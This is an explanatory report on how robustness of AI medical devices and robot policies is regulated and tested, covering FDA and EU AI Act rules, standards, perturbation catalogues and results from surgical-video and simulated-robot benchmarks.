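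Suppose, for illustration, that a surgeon can choose among five verbs, four names for the needle, six ways of saying where it is and five ways of phrasing the request. That makes 600 commands. Testing each command at five levels of smoke, five of lighting and five of delay gives 75,000 conditions. With 50 one-minute trials per condition, the tests would run continuously for about seven years, and they would still include only commands that the testers had thought of.

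A suite avoids most of this work by changing one thing at a time or by sampling the combinations. But the FDA's doubt also applies to sampling, because a sample can only be representative of a known range of inputs, and nobody has a full list of what surgeons might say to a robot. This is less of a problem for the physical disturbances, because engineers can measure smoke and delay, so testers can at least describe the range they have covered.

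Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering how to assess risk over realistic conversations, because a device that starts by giving information may end up directing a patient to act. A chatbot also works in a closed loop, because each answer influences what the patient says next. Testing it with isolated questions would miss errors that build up over several turns.

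The paper may not apply to the needle robot. The FDA defines generative AI as models that generate synthetic content, including images, video, audio, text and "other digital content". A vision-language-action model generates movements, which might or might not count as synthetic content. Either way, the argument about open-ended inputs applies to the robot's spoken commands.

### Benchmarking, then clinical confirmation

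The FDA is considering an alternative modelled loosely on how doctors qualify. A device would first go through *benchmarking*, a non-clinical evaluation with well-defined, reusable tests and datasets. Lenz explains that benchmarking measures performance at one point in time and is meant to show whether the device has the clinical knowledge, analytic ability, safety behaviour and generalisability that its intended use requires. A robustness suite would fit naturally into this stage.

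*Clinical confirmation* would follow, because benchmarks may miss problems with users, workflow or patient populations. The FDA mentions several possible methods:

- Researchers run the device on inputs from past patients.
- A hospital runs it in the background of normal care without acting on its output, which the FDA calls shadow deployment.
- The device deals with standardised patients, who present the same case each time.
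- Clinicians judge its outputs.
- Researchers conduct a prospective study, which may be a randomised trial.

Most of these methods suit a device that answers questions or interprets images better than they suit a robot. Video of past operations has the same limit as recordings of insulin doses, because it can't show what the robot's own choices would have led to. Shadow deployment has this limit too. It could show that the policy would have moved the gripper 3 millimetres further left, but not whether the needle would then have slipped. A robot has to act on a mock abdomen, an animal or a patient before anyone can see the consequences of its errors.

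The FDA would also evaluate the final product as users receive it, not just the general-purpose model inside. This is a sensible condition for robustness tests, because a suite that tests only the policy would miss failures caused by other parts of the product. For example, a policy that handles reworded text well in a simulator may still fail in an operating room if the speech recognition software mishears the surgeon.

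The amount of evidence a device needs could depend on where it falls on two scales, one for what it does and one for how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The first scale rises from giving information, through directing someone's action and acting under supervision, to acting with full autonomy. A needle robot would score high on this scale and, since it works inside a patient, probably on the second too. However, the law firm Covington (2026) points out that it is unclear how a developer should use a device's position on these scales to choose particular tests, or how the positions relate to the three existing classes of medical device. For example, a developer could tell from the scales that the needle robot is risky, but not how much smoke it should tolerate.

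Lenz makes a more basic objection: benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation under new names, and the FDA should have started with design inputs. The FDA's paper discusses the standards a device should meet, but not how a manufacturer should write requirements for a product whose outputs vary. Without such requirements, the manufacturer has no basis for acceptance criteria. The objection seems right, and it applies to robustness suites as much as to other tests. The FDA acknowledges that sample sizes and endpoints are unsettled, and asks for advice on both.

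The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this before for other devices but has been reluctant to do it.

The FDA aims to issue formal guidance eventually. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) cites an interview in which Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, said to expect both broad guidance on generative AI and narrower documents on particular topics. Meanwhile, in 2026 the FDA gave its Breakthrough Device designation to at least two generative systems that draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to review, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read. The designation is meant to help with development and review, but it does not authorise the device's sale.

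### The European Union's robustness requirement

The EU has gone further than the United States in one respect, by writing robustness into a law on AI. Article 15 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings, particularly those caused by interaction with people or other systems. A manufacturer can meet this requirement partly with backup systems or fail-safe plans. It must also state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use.

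This wording is broad enough to cover all four places where a perturbation can enter. A noisy camera or a worn motor is a fault in the system, smoke is a feature of the surroundings, and an oddly phrased command comes from interaction with a person. But the article does not list natural perturbations, severity levels or pass marks. It is more specific about hostile perturbations, naming attacks such as poisoned training data and adversarial examples. For measurement, it relies on benchmarks that the European Commission is asked to encourage others to develop.

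A medical device counts as high-risk under the Act if the AI is the device itself or a safety component of it, and if the EU's Medical Device Regulation requires an independent organisation, called a notified body, to assess the device. A surgical robot that runs on a learned policy would meet both conditions. The manufacturer would have to satisfy both laws, but the notified body would check the AI requirements as part of the ordinary device assessment.

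The Medical Device Regulation already applies and has its own robustness requirements. Software must perform repeatably and reliably for its intended use. Manufacturers must also reduce the risks from foreseeable outside influences. The law's examples of these include magnetic fields, humidity and temperature, which are familiar hazards for electrical equipment. It gives no comparable examples of hazards for a learned policy, such as an unfamiliar camera angle or a lookalike needle.

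Article 15 was due to apply to these devices from August 2, 2027, but the 2026 Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act, postponed this to August 2, 2028. The Omnibus set an earlier date, December 2, 2027, for systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software. The rules for medical devices may still change, because in December 2025 the Commission proposed moving the devices to a part of the Act under which Article 15 would not apply to them directly. The EU would instead introduce AI requirements through medical device law.

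### What the standards specify

Article 15 is so general that its practical meaning will depend heavily on technical standards. If the EU officially recognises a standard for one of the article's requirements, a manufacturer that follows it is legally presumed to meet that requirement. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, have a joint committee writing standards for the AI Act. International bodies have separate projects, some specific to medical devices.

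| Standard | Subject | Status | Specific perturbations or a process? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Overview of ways to assess the robustness of neural networks | Published in 2021 as a technical report | A survey of methods |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Use of mathematical proof to assess robustness | Published in 2023 | A process, in which the user defines the disturbances |
| IEC 63450 | Technical verification and validation of AI-enabled medical devices | In development in 2025 | Methods, according to its working title |
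| IEC 63521 | Performance evaluation of medical devices that use machine learning | In development in 2025 | A process, according to its working title |
| prEN 18229-2 (CEN-CENELEC) | Accuracy and robustness under the AI Act | In development in 2025 | A general framework for AI systems in many industries |

ISO/IEC 24029-2 differs most from a test suite. A suite tries a limited number of disturbances, whereas a proof can cover every disturbance within a defined range. Take a model $f$ that classifies an X-ray $x$ as normal or abnormal. An engineer might try to prove that

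$$f(x')=f(x)\quad\text{for every } x' \text{ with } \lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

The condition on the right means that no pixel in the altered image $x'$ differs from the original by more than $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 1% of the brightness scale, a successful proof rules out a changed answer for any pattern of brightening and darkening up to 1%, including patterns nobody would think to test. The proof does not cover stronger changes or show that the original answer was correct. The standard leaves the choice of $\varepsilon$ to the user.

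Proofs of this kind are difficult for large networks, and a closed loop makes them harder. An engineer would have to show what follows from each slightly altered movement of the needle robot, which requires a mathematical model of the needle, the gripper and the tissue. Statistical testing over many trials is more realistic for such a robot. ISO and IEC have been working on a third part of the 24029 series, which covers statistical methods.

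A standard that describes a process can apply to both an X-ray reader and a surgical robot, and because it lists no specific tests, developers can't train their devices to pass them. But two manufacturers could follow the same process and test different perturbations at different severities, so a hospital couldn't compare their results fairly. A common test suite for surgical robots would need a document as specific as the ECG standards, written for particular tasks such as picking up a needle.

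## How are the perturbations chosen and their severity set?

Testers should start from a device's intended use and a risk analysis, then list what could vary in practice. For each item, they choose a measurable quantity, such as the share of the image that smoke hides, and set severity levels. They check that the task is still possible at each level and freeze the list before testing any device. The most detailed examples come from simulations of general-purpose robots, whose designers had no patients or medical intended use to start from.

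### From intended use to a list

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) describes the early steps for AI products of any kind. Developers list the disturbances a product may meet, such as sensor noise, delayed data or objects out of place. They estimate how often each will occur, how strong it will be and how much harm a resulting error could do. They then set an *application boundary*, the level of disturbance up to which the product should still work. For each disturbance inside the boundary, they choose and justify a target range for the score.

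Suppose recordings of operations showed that smoke rarely hides more than 20% of the endoscope's view. The team building the needle robot might set the boundary at 20% and require a certain success rate at 10% and at 20%. Beyond the boundary, Poretschkin and colleagues expect the product to detect the problem and respond, for example by handing control to the user. The boundary therefore also determines the correct response when smoke hides the needle, so the robot should pick up the needle at 15% smoke but stop at 60%.

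The list can still miss perturbations, and one way to find them is to go through the equipment part by part. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for a simulated robot arm in *LIBERO-RIG*. They found that earlier suites had varied the camera's viewpoint but not its calibration to the arm, the rate at which the controller runs or the wear on the gripper pads. Their own list has 11 such properties of the hardware and its setup, most of which have counterparts in a surgical robot.

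Other teams have produced quite different lists. *Colosseum V2* (2026) has 19 perturbations, including one that replaces the command with random words and a condition that applies every perturbation at once.

### LIBERO-MOR as a worked catalogue

The list that Chen and colleagues published for LIBERO-MOR is a useful example because it gives the exact settings for every level. The table below lists its 22 perturbation types, with average retention ratios for the seven models in simulation.

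| Group | Perturbation types | Example of the three levels | Average retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision (10) | Gaussian noise, motion blur, defocus blur, compression, brightness, shadow, splashes, occlusion, camera shake, shifted camera | A shape hides 10%, 20% or 40% of the image | 55.4% |
| Language (4) | Paraphrase, ambiguous command, distracting extra content, typing or speech-recognition errors | Each character has a 3%, 10% or 24% chance of corruption | 56.4% |
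| Position sensing (3) | Noise in joint readings, noise in the gripper's reported position and angle, missing readings | Position noise with a standard deviation of 1, 3 or 5 cm | 54.0% |
| Action (3) | Noisy movements, delayed commands, dropped commands | Delay of 1, 3 or 5 control steps | 60.8% |
| Environment (2) | Changed weight and friction of objects, extra objects | 1, 3 or 5 extra objects | 73.8% |

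Chen and colleagues ran each perturbation at three levels on 40 tasks, with five repeats. Each model therefore needed

$$22\times3\times40\times5=13{,}200$$

perturbed trials, plus 200 clean ones for comparison. Clean performance ranged from 79% to 97%, and success under perturbation from 40% to 63%.

Hiding part of the image reduced performance the most, with an average retention ratio of 32.7%. Noise in the gripper's reported position came next, at 39.1%, and extra objects had the least effect, at 78.0%. The effects of some perturbations varied widely between models. Motion blur left UniVLA with 2.3% of its clean performance, but TBD-VLA kept about 68% at every level of blur.

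The drop from clean performance is harder to interpret. Images at the mildest compression setting, JPEG quality 90, normally look almost the same as the originals, yet π0.5 fell from 97% to 74.5% on them and TBD-VLA fell from 95.5% to 64.5%. π0.5 also did better when more extra objects were added to the scene, rising from 75.5% with one object to 93% with five. Something other than the named perturbation may have differed between the clean and perturbed trials, although the published results do not show what. Comparisons between models under the same perturbation are probably more reliable than the size of the drop from clean performance.

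The settings would also need to change for surgery. A 5 cm error in the gripper's reported position is longer than many suture needles.

### Choosing what to measure

A good parameter changes one thing, in units that another laboratory can reproduce. Some LIBERO-MOR settings do not meet both criteria. For missing position readings, the mildest level drops 10% of them and repeats the previous value, while the medium level drops half and substitutes zero. A model that fails at the medium level may be unable to cope with frequent gaps, or it may react badly to zeros. Delay is set in control steps, and five steps last longer on a robot with a slower control loop. Setting the delay in milliseconds would make the test comparable across robots.

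Even a precise number may not be enough to establish how severe a perturbation is. Cui and colleagues also added noise to the gripper's reported position and angle, at five levels that went up to 50 mm and 8 degrees. The model OpenVLA-OFT averaged 96.4% success over those levels, but it succeeded in only 52% of trials under the mildest noise in LIBERO-MOR, which was 10 mm and 5 degrees.

Cui and colleagues corrupted only the readings that the policy received. When they instead corrupted the controller's estimate by 2 cm, success on one group of tasks fell from 96% to 47%, so the effect of noise depends greatly on where it enters. But Chen and colleagues also describe their noise as a change to the policy's inputs, so the two descriptions do not explain the disagreement. A suite's developers have to publish its code as well as its settings, or two laboratories may run different tests under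 the same name.

### Setting the severity levels

Many perturbations have several parameters. A worn actuator may be both slow and slightly misaligned, so testers need a way to combine the two into one severity level. Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, do this for robots in simulation by dividing each change $\Delta p_i$ by a standard unit $\sigma_i$ and treating the results as the sides of a right-angled figure:

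$$u_i=\frac{\Delta p_i}{\sigma_i},\qquad r=\sqrt{u_1^2+u_2^2+\dots}$$

The three severity levels are $r=2$, $4$ and $8$. For actuators, the unit of delay is 16 milliseconds and the unit of misalignment is 0.90 degrees. A medium perturbation ($r=4$) could therefore be a delay of 64 milliseconds alone, or a delay of 45 milliseconds combined with a misalignment of about 2.5 degrees.

Sawada and Kasahara chose the actuator units by replaying a fixed series of commands and measuring how far the arm strayed from its path. The three levels produce errors of about 10, 20 and 40 mm. Engineers could do the same for the needle robot on a bench, choosing errors small enough to be relevant to a needle.

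They had no such measure for language, so their levels have an order but no measured distance between them. The mild level changes individual words, the medium level also rewrites phrases, and the strong level also changes the form of the whole sentence. Chen and colleagues use numbers for paraphrases, giving each word a 20%, 50% or 85% chance of being replaced by a synonym, but this measures how much of the sentence changes, not how much harder it becomes to understand.

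Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCasa-Shift*, calibrated their levels without running a policy at all. Their suite tests a simulated household robot on long kitchen tasks under four perturbations:

- They dim the lights to 80%, 60% or 40% of normal.
- They turn the external camera by up to 2, 6 or 10 degrees.
- They move and turn the robot's starting position, with typical shifts of 2, 5 or 10 cm.
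- They blur the images with a filter of width 1, 2 or 4.

To check these settings, the researchers took four tasks with three starting scenes each and rendered every scene under 13 conditions, one clean and 12 perturbed. For each of the 156 rendered scenes, they checked that the simulator had started correctly and that only the intended factor had changed. They then froze the severity levels.

Leaving the policy out of this process avoids a circular test. If testers strengthened the blur until one policy lost a third of its successes, the "medium" level would reflect that policy's weakness, and later policies would be tested at a level fitted to it.

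The same level number can mean very different things for different perturbations. Wang, Liu and colleagues tested a policy, GR00T N1.5, that succeeded in 73.8% of clean trials. The strongest dimming lowered that rate by only 2.5 percentage points, while the strongest blur reduced it to zero. Turning the camera by up to 6 degrees lowered it by 18.8 points, but turning it by up to 10 degrees lowered it by 13.8. The researchers therefore treat the levels as a ranking within each perturbation. A hospital would learn little from a manufacturer's claim to have passed "level 3" unless the manufacturer also gave the setting.

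Severity levels should extend past the range that developers used in training, at least where the intended use does. *Fluoroscopy-Guided Motion Management in Particle Therapy* (Li, Furutani and Beltran, 2026) gives an example from software that aligns medical images. A network trained on image pairs up to 10 pixels apart will often make large errors on pairs 15 pixels apart, which a suite that stopped at 10 would miss.

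Poretschkin and colleagues recommend setting severity levels from how often each disturbance occurs in use, but none of these robotics suites does so. A medical suite could do this by measuring smoke, blur and delay in a large sample of real operations. The mild level might then be the median and the strong level the 99th percentile.

### Checking that the task is still possible

Cui and colleagues required evidence that each of their 210 combinations of task group, perturbation and level could be solved, because a robot that fails an impossible task has not shown a lack of robustness. Either a controller that knew the exact fault or at least one of the tested models had to complete a task under those conditions. They also checked that the goal stayed visible when they moved the camera. These checks show that success is possible, but not how often an ideal policy would succeed.

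Other suites offer weaker assurance that a perturbed task can still be completed. Wang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator checks do not guarantee that the robot can finish the task. LIBERO-MOR's strongest setting for ambiguous commands removes descriptive details with a probability of 92%, yet the robot must still achieve the original goal. If a scene contains two bowls and the command no longer specifies which one, even a perfect policy might have to guess. Some of the performance loss that Chen and colleagues measured for language perturbations could therefore be unavoidable. A test suite for surgical robots should either exclude such commands or count a request for clarification as correct.

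### Choosing the tasks

The tasks also need screening, because perturbations reveal little about a task that the robot rarely completes. Wang, Liu and colleagues fixed a list of 16 kitchen tasks and ran GR00T N1.5 on each ten times under clean conditions. They dropped any task with three successes or fewer, ran the rest ten more times, and kept the four tasks with at least 12 successes in 20.

This filter is rough because the samples are small. Rinsing a sink basin passed, with successes in all of its first ten trials but only four of the next ten. Steaming food in a microwave fell one success short of passing.

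The researchers also tried two other models. One succeeded in one of 40 clean trials and the other in two. Neither qualified for perturbation testing, so the results cover one model on four tasks.

This kind of screening makes sense for research into why robots fail, but not for evaluating a medical device. The device's intended use determines its tasks, and a manufacturer should not be able to drop one because the device does it badly. The general-purpose models that Sun and colleagues tested on needle picking succeeded at most 10% of the time, so all of them would have missed the 60% cutoff. For a product sold to pick up needles, that result should end the evaluation as a failure.

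### Freezing the list

Testers then fix every remaining choice before they see any results. Sawada and Kasahara paired each starting position with a particular perturbation in advance and used the same pairs for every model. Otherwise, a tester could rerun a difficult condition from a more favourable starting position, perhaps without intending to cheat.

Chen and colleagues recorded all 13,200 trials in a file and published its *hash*, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Some results for two models carried the hash of an older version of the file. Chen and colleagues disclosed the mismatch and kept those results after matching each trial to the current list.

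### A list for each task, or one for everyone?

Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025) argue in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* that foundation models need separate tests for each medical task. Foundation models are large models that developers can adapt to many uses. They can receive so many kinds of input that testing every kind is impractical, so Xian, Baker and colleagues would focus on the problems that people expect in a particular use.

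Xian and colleagues surveyed more than 50 biomedical foundation models and found no reported robustness assessment for 31.4% of them. The most common evidence of robustness, reported for 33.3% of the models, was similar performance on several datasets. They consider this evidence weak because the differences between the datasets are usually unknown. Tests on data from outside sites were reported for only 9.8%, and tests on deliberately shifted data for 5.9%. The survey covers published models, not authorised medical devices, so it does not show what manufacturers submit to regulators.

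One proposed way to choose perturbations is a *robustness specification*, a list of the conditions that matter for one task. An example for software that drafts reports on MRI scans includes scanners from the four largest vendors, common image artifacts, and typing errors in the request. The software may refuse to write a report if the image is too poor. For text, typing errors and misleading medical details would take priority over random changes to letters, which may produce sentences that no clinician would write.

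The example specification is only a starting point for a test suite, because it gives no severity level for "common imaging artifacts" and no pass mark. Xian and colleagues expect developers to turn each item into a few quantitative tests.

With one common list of perturbations, hospitals could compare devices fairly, and manufacturers would have less room to choose easy tests. A company selling UniVLA, for example, would have a reason to leave motion blur off its own list.

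A common list of perturbations also has drawbacks, because it may include conditions that a device will never encounter and developers can train for the items on it. Cui and colleagues compared OpenVLA-OFT with a version given extra training on the perturbations in LIBERO-Plus. The extra training raised the success rate with a turned camera from 70% to 87%, but the two versions scored within two percentage points of each other under hardware faults that were not visible to the camera.

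These positions can be reconciled, because Xian and colleagues want the research community to endorse each specification. All makers of needle-picking robots could then use the same list of tests, and makers of MRI software could share another. Manufacturers could add tests from their own risk analysis but not remove any. This seems better for medical devices, though someone would have to write and maintain a list for each task.

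Radiation oncology offers an early attempt. Particle therapy uses protons or heavier ions, which stop at a chosen depth and so spare the tissue beyond a tumour. If the tumour moves as the patient breathes, the beam may miss part of it. Lung tumours can move by up to 30 mm, and near the end of a proton beam's range, a 1 cm change in depth can alter the dose by up to 90%. Researchers are developing AI that tracks tumours in live X-ray images, and Li and colleagues propose four categories of tests for it:

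- **Geometry:** testers shift, rotate or rescale the images and measure how much tracking worsens.
- **Image quality:** they reduce the X-ray exposure, add noise, or use images from unfamiliar hospitals and equipment.
- **Adversarial inputs:** they search for small changes that cause the worst errors and add realistic decoys, such as surgical clips.
- **Explanations:** they check whether maps of the image areas that influenced the model stay consistent and match what clinicians consider relevant.

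Only the first three measure robustness in the sense of retained performance. The categories have no severity levels yet. Li and colleagues say a full protocol will need a dedicated standardisation effort, and they expect future community standards to set the pass thresholds.

Some of these trackers would also train on each patient's images minutes before treatment, so no regulator could approve the finished model in advance. Li and colleagues expect regulators to approve the training and checking procedure once, and a medical physicist to then test and sign off on each patient's model.

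## How are sensor noise, lighting change and actuator disturbance reproduced, and what do they reveal?

Testers reproduce image disturbances either by altering stored images with a formula or by changing the real scene in front of the camera. They usually reproduce actuator disturbances by adding errors to the policy's commands. In the image tests, models for surgical video can lose much of their accuracy in smoke, blood or low light. In simulation, a general-purpose robot failed completely when the errors in its movements reached 5% of the allowed range. There is much less evidence on surgical robots, and the errors that testers inject are simpler than those of a worn, cable-driven instrument.

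### Altering an image with a formula

Many image suites follow the approach of ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. ImageNet-C alters ordinary photographs by computer, for example by adding noise or changing the contrast, to measure how many more mistakes a model makes. Image researchers call these perturbations *corruptions*.

*Robust Federated Anomaly Detection Using Dual-Signal Autoencoders* (2025) describes a software library for endoscopy with 16 image corruptions, including reflections, motion blur, sensor noise and lens distortion. A tester supplies a clean image and a severity level from 1 to 5, and the library returns the altered image.

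*DGGAN* (2025), a paper on restoring poor endoscopic video, gives typical formulas. In the table, $J(x)$ is the brightness of the clean image at point $x$, and $I(x)$ is the brightness after the change.

| Disturbance | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | $I(x)=J(x)+n(x)$ | Add a random amount, $n$, to each pixel |
| Motion blur | $I(x)=k(x)\otimes J(x)$ | Mix each pixel with its neighbours, in proportions set by $k$ |
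| Low light | $I(x)=J(x)\,L(x)+n(x)$ | Dim each pixel by a factor $L$, then add noise |
| Smoke | $I(x)=J(x)\,t(x)+A\,(1-t(x))$ | Let through a share $t$ of the light and fill the rest with smoke of brightness $A$ |

The smoke formula explains why a thin haze can make a needle hard to find. Suppose the needle has a brightness of 0.8 and the tissue 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the smoke has a brightness of 0.9 and lets through 40% of the light, the needle becomes 0.86 and the tissue 0.66. Both are brighter, but the difference between them has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.2.

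Formulas are easy to apply and exactly repeatable, but the name of a corruption can be misleading. Guo and colleagues call one of their image perturbations motion blur, yet their formula spreads each pixel equally in all directions over a small square, which is closer to a slight loss of focus. The model π0 succeeded in 93.7% of simulated trials with this blur, compared with 96.0% of clean trials. A later model from the same family, π0.5, failed almost every trial under the strongest motion blur in LIBERO-MOR.

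### Why a dimmed image is not a dark scene

In *SegSTRONG-C*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that test suites in the style of ImageNet-C miss how effects interact when a camera forms an image. In their example, a camera becomes more sensitive in low light, which makes its noise more visible. Dimming a stored image does not add this noise.

Darkening an image in software makes an easier test than dimming the light, because the software reduces the noise along with the brightness. As a simplified example, suppose part of a well-lit image has a brightness of 200 and random noise of about 4, a signal-to-noise ratio of 50. Dividing every pixel by four lowers the brightness to 50 and the noise to 1, so the ratio is still 50. Turning the lamp down to a quarter also lowers the brightness to 50, but the sensor's own noise may stay near 4, which reduces the ratio to 12.5. The camera may then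 amplify the image fourfold, which restores the brightness to 200 but raises the noise to 16.

The low-light formula in *DGGAN* partly corrects this by adding noise after the dimming, but someone still has to choose the right amount for a particular camera.

Recordings of real operations avoid the problem of realism, but they make it hard to isolate the effect of a disturbance. *SurgVisAgent* (2025) describes a public collection of smoky surgical images taken from videos of ten robot-assisted hysterectomies. The collection has 300 clear and 300 hazy images from each video, but they are not pairs showing the same scene with and without smoke. If a model does worse on the hazy images, the cause may be partly that the tools were in harder positions. Ding and colleagues point out that this is likely, because surgical smoke appears when a heated tool touches tissue, so smoky images tend to show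 tools in particular places. Matched pairs of real endoscopic images are hard to obtain, so *SurgVisAgent* uses computer-generated low-light and overexposed images.

### Replaying the same movements in fog and blood

SegSTRONG-C, a public competition that Ding and colleagues ran in 2024, used a robot to make the pairs. Models had to mark every pixel that belongs to a surgical instrument, a task called tool segmentation. A policy or safety system could use these markings to locate the gripper.

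The team worked with two arms of a da Vinci surgical robot and a stereo endoscope:

1. They calibrated the cameras and arms, steered the arms by hand through free space, and recorded the movements.
2. The robot replayed each recording in front of a black background, where only the instruments showed. Software outlined the instruments, and human annotators checked the outlines and corrected the bad ones.
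3. The robot replayed the recording in front of animal tissue to produce a clean video.
4. It then repeated the movements with a different tissue behind the instruments, with fog from a fog machine, with fake blood, and with the camera light turned down.

The instruments followed the same path every time, so their outlines against the black background served as the correct answers for all the other versions. The noise stress test for ECG software reuses expert marks in the same way. Ding and colleagues, however, disturbed the scene itself, so dimming the light also affected the camera's noise, as it would in an operating room.

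Each of the 17 recordings lasts 30 seconds and, at ten frames per second from two cameras, gives 600 images per condition. Competitors received 11 clean recordings for training and three recordings for validation, in both clean and changed-tissue versions. The organisers kept back the last three recordings and ranked the entries on the smoke, bleeding and low-light versions.

The main measure was the Dice score, which compares the pixels that a model marks with the correct ones:

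$$\text{Dice}=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of tool pixels the model marks correctly, $FP$ the number of other pixels it marks as tool, and $FN$ the number of tool pixels it misses. If a tool covers 10,000 pixels and the model finds 9,000 of them but also marks 1,000 tissue pixels as tool, the score is $18{,}000/20{,}000=0.9$ out of a possible 1.

Large areas dominate the Dice score, so the organisers added a second measure, normalised surface distance. This is the share of the model's outline and the correct outline that lies within 5 pixels of the other, in an image 480 pixels wide. It would probably be more informative than Dice for picking up a needle, since the robot must locate the gripper's edge.

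### How far the scores fell

Before judging the entries, Ding and colleagues trained six standard networks on the clean recordings, five times each, and averaged the results for each network. The table gives the average and range of the published Dice scores across the six networks.

| Condition | Average Dice score | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.947 | 0.908–0.970 |
| Changed tissue | 0.918 | 0.874–0.946 |
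| Smoke | 0.847 | 0.803–0.884 |
| Bleeding | 0.771 | 0.661–0.931 |
| Low light | 0.733 | 0.678–0.797 |

Scores on clean images were again a poor guide to scores on degraded ones. UNet++ and nnUNet both scored 0.970 on clean images, but with fake blood UNet++ scored 0.931 and nnUNet 0.752. Outline accuracy fell more than the Dice scores did. In low light, UNet++ kept 81% of its clean Dice score but only 69% of its clean surface-distance score.

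The disturbances also caused different kinds of error. In smoke, the networks sometimes marked pale patches of smoke as tools. Blood covered parts of the instruments, so the networks missed them. Low light caused both errors. A robot that relied on these markings might steer by a patch of smoke marked as a tool, or lose track of its own gripper when the networks missed it.

Large general-purpose models were no more robust. When the researchers gave SAM 3 a written description of the tools to find, its score fell from 0.613 on clean images to 0.002 in low light.

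A network may fail in smoke because it has never seen smoke or because smoke hides information it needs. To separate these causes, the researchers retrained networks on images from the disturbed condition. UNet++ then reached 0.965 with blood and 0.966 in smoke, close to its clean score of 0.970, so unfamiliarity explains most of those losses. In low light it reached only 0.940, and another network, Mask2Former, reached 0.865 compared with 0.958 on clean images, so some of the loss in low light seems to come from missing information. The difference matters for acceptance criteria because a manufacturer can correct unfamiliarity through training but may need a better lamp or camera to recover missing detail.

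Ten teams entered the competition. Across the three hidden conditions, ICVS-2AI had the best Dice scores in smoke (0.9657) and low light (0.9102), and UBCRCL had the best score with blood (0.9424). Ding and colleagues report the average of these three scores, 0.9394, as the winners' result. Each team's own average over the three conditions was lower, at 0.930 for ICVS-2AI and 0.929 for UBCRCL. Both are far above the standard networks, although the teams knew which disturbances to expect and prepared for them.

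SegSTRONG-C includes each disturbance at only one strength, so its results do not show how much smoke a model can tolerate. The hidden test used just three recordings. The tools moved through free space, so they never gripped a needle or pulled on tissue.

### How well do digital imitations work?

The same experiments roughly measure how closely computer-made corruptions resemble real ones. Ding and colleagues trained the two networks with red ellipses to imitate blood, computer-generated clouds to imitate smoke, and reduced brightness and contrast to imitate low light. They then tested the networks on real blood, smoke and low light.

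| Network and test condition | No imitations in training | Imitations in training | Real disturbed images in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNet++, smoke | 0.866 | 0.942 | 0.966 |
| UNet++, low light | 0.782 | 0.850 | 0.940 |
| Mask2Former, smoke | 0.867 | 0.948 | 0.947 |
| Mask2Former, low light | 0.741 | 0.806 | 0.865 |

Artificial smoke was nearly as useful as real fog. Artificial darkness closed at most about half the gap, as expected if dimming leaves out the extra noise. The training sets also differed in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive. The competition entries were less consistent. Two teams, UBCRCL and SK, both dimmed their training images, but UBCRCL scored 0.903 in real low light and SK scored 0.537.

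This suggests that a test suite may be able to simulate smoke with formulas, but should test low light by dimming a real lamp. But the fog came from a machine, so the results do not show how closely either the fog or the simulated smoke matches smoke from burning tissue.

Video from real operations offers a partial check. Ding and colleagues trained a tool detector on CholecTrack20, a collection of surgical videos in which smoke and bleeding occur naturally. The detector's average precision, a measure of how well it finds the tools, was 0.761 over the whole test set, 0.736 on images with bleeding and 0.738 on images with smoke. The differences are probably small because the training data already contained both.

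### Different procedures have different weak points

More recent benchmarks cover other kinds of endoscopy. *On the Robustness of Temporal Vision-Language Models for Surgical Endoscopy Videos* (2026) reports how six corruptions affect models that link surgical video to text. On CholecT50, a set of gallbladder-removal videos, smoke did the most harm, reducing the accuracy of standard models to about 7%. On two sets of gastrointestinal videos, the worst corruption was motion blur, sensor noise or loss of focus, depending on the model. Worst-case accuracy on one of these sets was as low as 0.4%. A version the researchers trained for robustness raised this to about 20%, which would still be too low for clinical use.

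These results support separate test suites for different procedures. A colonoscope is seldom exposed to the smoke that heated instruments produce during abdominal surgery, but it is often moving and close to a wet, shiny surface.

*DepthPolyp* (2026), which concerns software that outlines growths in the colon, organises such tests in a useful way. The researchers trained five networks on clean images and again on degraded ones, then tested both versions on both kinds of image. Networks trained on clean images lost between 15.5% and 22.4% of their Dice score on degraded images. Testing the networks trained on degraded images on clean ones shows whether gaining robustness has reduced their accuracy on clean images, which matters to a hospital because most of its images may be good.

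### Disturbing the movements of a robot

Guo and colleagues tested faulty movements in simulations of general-purpose robot arms handling household objects. They altered each of the policy's commands before the arm carried it out.

A command is a list of numbers that specifies the arm's movement and the gripper's action. The table shows the five action perturbations and the success rate of π0, the most robust of the three standard models tested.

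| Perturbation | What happens to each number in the command | Intended to represent | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No change | Clean condition | 96.0% |
| Uniform noise | A new random error at each step, up to 0.04 either way | Imprecise motors and sensors | 63.5% |
| Gaussian noise | A new random error at each step, usually small and occasionally large | Vibration and irregular motor response | 31.4% |
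| Bias | The same error of 0.03 at every step | Wear or a drifting calibration | 23.0% |
| Random flips | A 5% chance of an extreme value | A communication fault or a sticking motor | 52.7% |
| Sudden spikes | A 5% chance of a jump of size 1 | A surge in the control signal | 51.7% |

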